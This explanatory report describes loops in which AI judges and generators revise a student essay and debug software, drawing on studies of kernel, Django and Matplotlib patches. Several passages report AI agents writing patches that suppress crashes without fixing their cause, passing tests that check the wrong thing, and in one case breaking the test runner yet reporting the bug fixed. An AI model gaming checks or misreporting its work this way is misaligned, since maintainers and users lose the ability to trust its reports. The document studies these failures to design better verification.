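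A small sample was enough here only because the difference was large. Two good writers would be much closer. To tell a 55% preference from an even split, the researchers would need about 400 comparisons, preferably by readers from outside the company. If those comparisons cost about as much as the rankings in the study of edits, the total would be around $4,000, which is little compared with the cost of training.

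### A procedure for one essay

Most people who want to improve an essay won't train a judge or a generator, but they can use what these studies found. For the 600-word street essay, they could adapt the revision loop described earlier, which always keeps the best version so far:

1. **Collect the material.** Give the generator the assignment, the student's draft and the student's notes, along with the town's accident records. Tell it to use no other facts.
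2. **Write four or five criteria.** Include at least one that rewards leaving things out, such as "every sentence helps to persuade a resident who drives to work". Describe what counts as answering an objection, so that merely mentioning one earns nothing.
3. **Test the judge.** Choose five paragraphs from opinion columns that the teacher admires and have the generator rewrite each from the same facts at the same length. If the judge doesn't prefer the original in most cases, in both orders, change the criteria or the judge. Avoid famous columns, which the judge may remember.
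4. **Ask for passages.** Have the judge mark up to five weak passages and name the fault in each. The student or teacher crosses out any complaint that seems wrong before the generator sees the list.
5. **Revise and compare.** The generator changes only the marked passages. A program checks the word count, looks for figures that aren't in the notes, and compares sentence length with the student's own writing. The judge then compares the revision with the best version in both orders.
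6. **Have a person read both versions.** If the judge prefers the revision, the student and the teacher each read the changed passages next to the old ones, without being told which is newer. The revision becomes the best version only if neither of them objects.
7. **Stop after three rounds.** Stop earlier if a round brings no accepted revision, or if the only complaints left are ones that the teacher has crossed out.

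The judge makes a few dozen calls at most, which should cost very little. People read only the passages that have changed, which takes perhaps five minutes a round. That is practical for a single essay, and it avoids relying on a judge that nobody has tested on this student's work. A school with thousands of essays would have to sample them, using the methods in the section on checking the judge.

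The third step applies Meta's idea at a much smaller scale. A judge choosing at random would pick all five originals only 3% of the time, so even this small test can detect a judge that favours machine prose. The test can't show that the judge is good at detecting anything else.

### One paragraph, two revisions

The following example is invented, including the scores, but it shows how the loop can go wrong. The student's draft has this paragraph:

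> Closing the street would be great for the shops. People on foot stop and look in windows, but drivers just go past. My aunt runs the bakery and she thinks nobody will come if they can't park outside. I think she is wrong.

The judge marks the first and last sentences as claims without evidence. The student's notes say that the council closed the street on four Saturdays in June and that the bakery counted its customers. The generator writes:

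> When the council closed the street for four Saturdays in June, my aunt's bakery served about 212 people each Saturday, compared with 190 on the four Saturdays before. She had thought nobody would come if they couldn't park outside. This is only one shop in one month.

The new paragraph is better because it answers the aunt's objection with a fact readers can check and makes clear that one shop proves little. It still sounds like the student. The judge picks it over the earlier version regardless of which is shown first, and the student and teacher agree.

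In the second round, the judge remarks that the paragraph considers only one objection and could say more about the benefits. The teacher is busy and doesn't cross this out. The generator writes:

> Our shops are central to the town, and closing the street would help them do well. During the June trial, the bakery had 12% more customers, which shows that people-friendly streets bring business as well as cleaner air. Some residents may worry about parking, deliveries, disabled access or traffic near the school. The council can address each of these concerns by planning carefully and talking openly with residents.

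Suppose the judge rates each version from 0 to 10 on three of the criteria. A program weights the ratings and divides by the maximum:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports its claims | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Deals with objections | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Keeps the student's voice | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Score | | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The second revision scores highest because it names four objections, though it answers none of them. Its phrase "careful planning and open dialogue" would fit any proposal. It replaces the customer counts with a percentage, which hides how small the numbers are, and gives no evidence for the claim about cleaner air. It no longer mentions the aunt, and it is 22% longer than the first revision.

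Comparing the two versions in both orders doesn't reveal the problem, because the judge picks the second revision each time. The program finds no invented figure either, since 12% follows from the notes. The student notices the problem when she reads the two paragraphs side by side, and says she would never write "economic energy". The teacher points out that a shopkeeper worried about parking would learn nothing from the new version.

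They reject the revision and correct the criterion that led to it, changing "Deals with objections" to "uses a fact or a reason to answer the fear that customers won't come without parking; naming other worries gets no points". Under the new wording, the judge again gives the first revision 7 but lowers the second from 9 to 3, which brings its total down to 0.59. The round produced no accepted revision, so the loop stops and returns the essay with the first revision in place.

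## A working loop for debugging

Unlike an essay, a patched program can be run to check whether the reported crash still happens and whether the tests pass. Running it doesn't show whether the patch removed the cause, damaged something that no test covers, or left code that other programmers can maintain. A debugging loop can run the program to answer the first two questions and use the judge and the human reviewer only for the rest.

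### Patches that hide the crash

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has many bugs whose only known symptom is a crash. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 of these bugs, found by Syzkaller, a program that runs large numbers of unusual inputs on the kernel. Each bug came with a crash report and an input that triggers the crash. AI agents wrote patches, and the researchers ran the triggering input on each patched kernel 25 times, because many kernel crashes happen only some of the time.

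With one attempt per bug, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but a judge considered its patch equivalent to the kernel developer's fix in only 20% of cases. The share of correct patches lies between those figures, since a patch can differ from the developer's and still be correct.

Some of the patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Suppose a kernel function crashes because a record it needs doesn't exist yet. The proper fix might be to create the record earlier. A quicker patch makes the function return immediately if the record is missing. The triggering input no longer causes a crash, but the function never does its work and no error message appears. Huang and colleagues call this pattern amputation. Other patches replaced a bad value with a valid one when they should have returned an error, or stopped the crash but left related data inconsistent.

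Letting an agent test its own patches made it much better at stopping crashes but hardly any better at matching the developer's fix. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results with and without a tool that compiled the kernel, ran the input that triggered the crash and reported the outcome.

| Share of bugs | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Crash stopped | 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Patch equivalent to the developer's | 15.0% | 15.3% |

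Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra successes were hidden errors. Training a generator on the crash test alone would risk reward hacking. The tool also took 33 minutes per bug, compared with less than five for the model's own work.

When the agent had the list of files the developer had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4%), but slightly more of its patches matched the developer's (17.2%). The differences are small, but they fit the idea that an agent has less reason to cover up the symptom when it knows where the fault is. In a loop, the generator should probably find the cause before it writes a patch.

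Running the code can also make a good patch look bad. Some patches fixed the reported crash, but the same input then set off an older bug elsewhere in the kernel.

### How accurate the kernel judge was

The judge in this study was Gemini 3 Flash. It compared the agent's patch with the developer's nine times, and the majority vote decided the verdict. Its instructions were to count two patches as equivalent only if they had the same structure and logic, apart from details such as variable names. Huang and colleagues checked the judge on 79 patches that other researchers had already compared with the developers' fixes by hand.

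| | People: equivalent | People: different |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: equivalent | 20 | 3 |
| Judge: different | 5 | 51 |

The judge was right about 71 of the 79 (90%). Always answering "different" would have been right about 54 (68%). Cohen's kappa is 0.76. The false-positive rate is 3 out of 54 (6%), which is very low compared with the judges in earlier sections.

The true accuracy may be slightly lower, because the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash after it beat three other models on these same patches. The bigger limitation is that the judge was given the correct fix. In a live debugging loop nobody has written the fix yet, so a judge has to work out what a good patch would do, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how well it would do that.

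### Tests as partial judges

Tests can accept a wrong patch even when the patch doesn't hide anything. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example from Django. Programs often send text to the screen in batches, and a "flush" command sends any waiting text immediately. In Django's output code, the flush command did nothing. The official test for the fix writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point.

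In two runs, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write flush automatically but left the flush command broken. The patch passed because a flush caused by writing and one caused by the command gave the same test result. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush, the patch failed. It also introduced a crash for output destinations that accept text but have no flush command. In two other runs, Devstral Small 2 repaired the command itself and passed all these checks.

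This is a single bug, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest making a habit of testing the exact operation the user complained about, with nothing else nearby that could produce the same result.

A patch can also stop the tests from running. In another of Gao's cases, an agent added an undefined name to a function that Django's test runner also uses. Neither of the requested tests started, yet the agent reported the bug fixed. A loop should therefore require a recorded pass for every named test on the final version of the patch, not just an absence of failures.

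Tests can also reject correct patches, as the OpenAI audits described in the first section showed. Some task descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro also left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI traces many of these faults to the way open-source projects work. A contributor and a maintainer may discuss a change at length, and the tests they add check that one change. Those tests can work well for the project but be unfair to a model that never saw the discussion and solved the problem differently. OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark.

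### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR published the study of SWE-bench Verified patches mentioned in the first section. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones without being told which were which. The projects had merged all the human patches into their official code.

Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 bugs. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found a much higher rate, but OpenAI had picked tasks that its model kept failing.

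The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even patches that were once merged would not always pass a second review. METR adjusted for this disagreement among reviewers by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge its patches on 27%, its adjusted merge rate is 27 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 40%, and the gap between the two rates shrinks from 33 points to 20. Across the five models in the study, the average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after.

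Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had new bugs, despite passing the tests. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than the Anthropic models'.

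These results have several limits. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR believes that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they ignored missing tests, which made the AI patches more likely to pass review. The bugs were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines.

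The 24-point gap also describes an earlier generation of agents, since the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. It isn't clear whether the gap has been growing or shrinking. Test scores rose about ten points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that led the field at their release.

More recent evidence from maintainers is less systematic. Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database software Apache DataFusion, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he still sees a lot of AI-written code that is correct but solves the wrong problem or fixes a symptom rather than the cause. Many of those patches probably came from a short prompt with little human checking, so they don't show what the same models could do in a careful loop.

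METR's November 2026 update covers current models, though it didn't repeat the maintainer study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But they remain weaker at judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

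Designing an evaluation and scoring arguments both resemble parts of a debugging loop, though neither involves fixing bugs. The first is much like deciding what to test, and the second is what a judge does. A model that writes excellent patches may therefore still need help deciding which ones to merge.

### Rubrics written from the codebase

One way to help a judge is to have an agent study the project first. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

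1. An agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the bug report and explores the code for up to 30 turns.
2. It writes about 20 yes-or-no criteria in four groups. They cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the report asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether it should behave properly when run. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.
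3. The generator writes 16 patches.
4. A judge, GPT-5, reads each patch and answers every criterion without running any code. A program turns the answers into a weighted score.
5. The system keeps the patch with the highest score.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing among the same 16 patches. A chosen patch counted as solving the task if it passed the project's hidden tests.

| How the system chose | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
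|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the rubric achieved 56% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one, compared with 41% for the best alternative. Each solve rate has a standard error of about two points, so a four-point lead could be partly luck, but the rubric performed best with both generators.

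The agent wrote more precise criteria after reading the code. For a bug in a parser, the component that interprets typed expressions, a rubric based on the bug report alone included the criterion that the patch "targets code paths handling relational operators". After exploring the project, the agent named the exact class and the method that the patch should add to it. When rubrics were written without access to the code, the share of tasks solved was 4.0 points lower with one generator and 1.4 points lower with the other.

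The precise version is easier to grade, but it also rules out correct patches that put the change somewhere else. Human-written fixes, all of which pass the tests, averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics and tended to lose points for editing the "wrong" place.

Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches with it also cost less than writing and running tests, at about $0.29 per task compared with $0.52. The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of judge. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, with the same rubrics, lowered the share of tasks solved by only 1.6 points. Rubrics from three open models gave a solve rate of 43–45%, roughly ten points lower than rubrics from the leading commercial models.

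### When the rubric and the tests disagree

The results in the table are based on the hidden tests, so a rubric got no credit for rejecting an incorrect patch that passed them. Raghavendra and colleagues studied such cases separately on a subset of 100 tasks. They had a model sort the objections to patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric.

The model classed 54% as substantive. Most often, the patch had missed the root cause or failed to handle an unusual case. The other 46% included demands for one particular solution, repeats of other criteria, and conflicts with the bug report. When the rubric and the tests agreed, the model classed 78% of the rubric's judgments as useful.

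GPT-5 did the sorting. It had also graded the patches, but this time it had longer to reason and could see the reference fix and the hidden tests. No person checked its labels, so the 54% is only a rough estimate. If it is about right, a rubric's objection to a patch that passes the tests is correct only slightly more than half the time. Such an objection is a good reason for someone to look at the patch, but not to discard it automatically.

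Tests and rubrics work better together. Raghavendra and colleagues selected better patches by combining the scores from agent-written tests and rubrics than by using either alone. This makes sense because a test can reveal behaviour that someone reading the code would miss, while a rubric can cover things that are hard to test, such as unnecessary changes.

### When models write the tests

Most bug reports arrive without a test, so a loop often needs a model to write one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. An agent received a task and wrote a program to accept or reject solutions. The researchers ran that program on solutions of known quality, including unusual but correct ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Of the 222 tasks, 47 were bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

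These programs were too strict, whereas the language-model judges in earlier sections tended to be too lenient. Across all tasks, the 19 models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones. Even the programs from the best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted only 67% of good solutions. On the bug fixes, the models' programs accepted 40% of valid patches on average.

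In the records of nine models, programs that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections of valid patches. Writing more patches won't help on those tasks. It would help if the errors were random. A program that wrongly rejected 60% of valid patches at random would still have a 92% chance of accepting at least one out of five.

This also explains why resistance to cheating can be a misleading measure. On the bug fixes, 17 of the 19 models wrote programs that accepted none of the attempts to cheat, but a program that rejects everything would also accept none of them.

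The agents could test their programs before submitting them, but this often failed to reveal the problem. Some agents tested only solutions that fit their own mistaken assumption, and others never confirmed that any correct solution passed. Some of the programs for checking bug fixes required particular text in the patch, or a repair in a particular place, and rejected valid patches before running any code. Asking GPT-6 Astra to reason more improved its programs for checking bug fixes by only one to four points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

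Yin and colleagues recommend checking that a program accepts two different correct solutions. That is difficult before anyone has fixed the bug, but a developer can use related behaviour that already works. If all 16 patches fail the same generated test, the test is the first thing to examine.

### Self-review and independent review

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into code and described them, which gave the critic examples with known answers. On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone. Today's models are far more capable, but inserting known bugs is still a good way to test a reviewer.

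A generator can test its own patch by looking for an input that breaks it. Yin and colleagues' results show the weakness of this method, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will test for the wrong thing. Rajasekaran used a separate evaluator at Anthropic for a similar reason, after finding that Claude praised its own work. A reviewer that starts from the bug report, without the generator's explanation, may understand the task differently.

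The reviewer's objections are also more useful if they come with code. An output object that makes the patch crash shows that the objection is correct, while a comment like "This may fail for some outputs" still needs to be checked. Gao's checks worked this way and exposed the faulty flush patch that the official test had accepted. But in a different project, a patch passed Gao's extra check and failed the official test, so independent checks should add to the project's tests rather than replace them.

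Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects before and after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Projects that adopted it reviewed human contributions faster, but they also received many more contributions, and those from bots took longer to review and merge. Over time, human contributions fell while the extra ones from bots kept coming. Tunc concludes that maintainers had more to do overall.

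A review backlog can quickly become unmanageable. DataFusion had about 300 patches waiting for review in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in less than three hours. Lamb points out that creating a patch now takes far less effort than reviewing it. A loop that sends every promising patch to a maintainer would make the backlog worse.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they wouldn't reject a patch simply because an AI had written it. Their willingness to review such a patch depended on whether it had a limited scope, reasons based on the project, and evidence beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a contributor who answers questions and someone who will take responsibility after the merge. A loop can prepare the scope, reasons, and evidence, but a person has to take responsibility.

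### One bug from report to merge

Matplotlib, a Python charting package, lets users place a small inset chart inside a larger one. A user reported a crash when saving such a chart with the "tight" option, which trims the white margins. To position the inset, Matplotlib needs a renderer, the component that does the drawing. During trimming, it calls the inset's positioning code without one. That code then tries to get a renderer from the figure (the whole picture), but it has no link to the figure, so the program crashes.

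For one of the bugs in Raghavendra and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B's patch returned a zero-size box whenever the renderer was missing. This stopped the crash and passed the hidden tests, but trimming now ignored the inset, so the saved picture no longer showed it in the right place. The patch scored low on the rubric, which required the inset to keep its size and position.

The same rubric also shows why somebody should edit the criteria. Four of its 22 items require the positioning code to have a link to the figure. A patch that gets the renderer from the main chart's figure and passes it on would work just as well but fail all four, scoring only 18/22, or 0.82, with equal weights.

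A loop for this bug could work as follows:

1. The developer runs the user's example on the old code, confirms the crash, and saves the example as a test.
2. An agent traces the crash and explains the cause in a few sentences. A maintainer reads the explanation before anyone writes a patch.
3. A model writes a test for what the user wanted. It saves the chart with and without trimming and checks that the inset covers the same part of the main chart both times, for sizes in inches and in percentages. The developer first tries the position check on two untrimmed pictures, where it should pass, and then moves the inset in one of them, which should make it fail.
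4. An agent drafts a rubric from the code. The maintainer deletes anything that prescribes one solution and keeps criteria such as "does not hide other errors".
5. The generator writes eight patches, and a program runs the new tests and the project's existing ones on each. A test that never starts doesn't count as a pass. If all eight patches fail the same new test, the developer checks the test.
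6. A judge that hasn't seen the generator's explanation scores the remaining patches against the rubric. It also tries to write code that breaks each one, and a program runs that code. Objections that the run doesn't confirm go to the maintainer as questions.
7. The maintainer sees the best patch with the cause, the test results and any open questions, and decides whether to merge it. If not, the generator gets the maintainer's comments and tries again. After three rounds, a person takes over the bug.

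Suppose three of the eight patches look promising. Patch A is a real patch from Qwen3-32B, and the other two are invented. Patch B gets a renderer from the main chart's figure but still returns an empty box if anything else goes wrong. Patch C gets the renderer the same way and changes nothing else.

| Check | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash is gone | yes | yes | yes |
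| The project's tests pass | yes | yes | yes |
| The inset is in the right place | no | yes | yes |
| Other errors remain visible | no | no | yes |

The position test removes A before the judge reviews it. B passes every test, because none of them makes the positioning code fail in a new way. The judge notices the leftover empty box and writes a short script that causes an error during the size calculation. With B, Matplotlib saves the picture without reporting an error and leaves the inset out of the trimming, whereas with C the user gets an error message.

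The maintainer therefore receives only C, which changes two lines. She asks whether the other kinds of inset have the same fault. They share the positioning code that C repairs, so the developer adds one of them to the position test, and the test passes. The maintainer merges the patch and the test, and the developer agrees to deal with any problems that users report.
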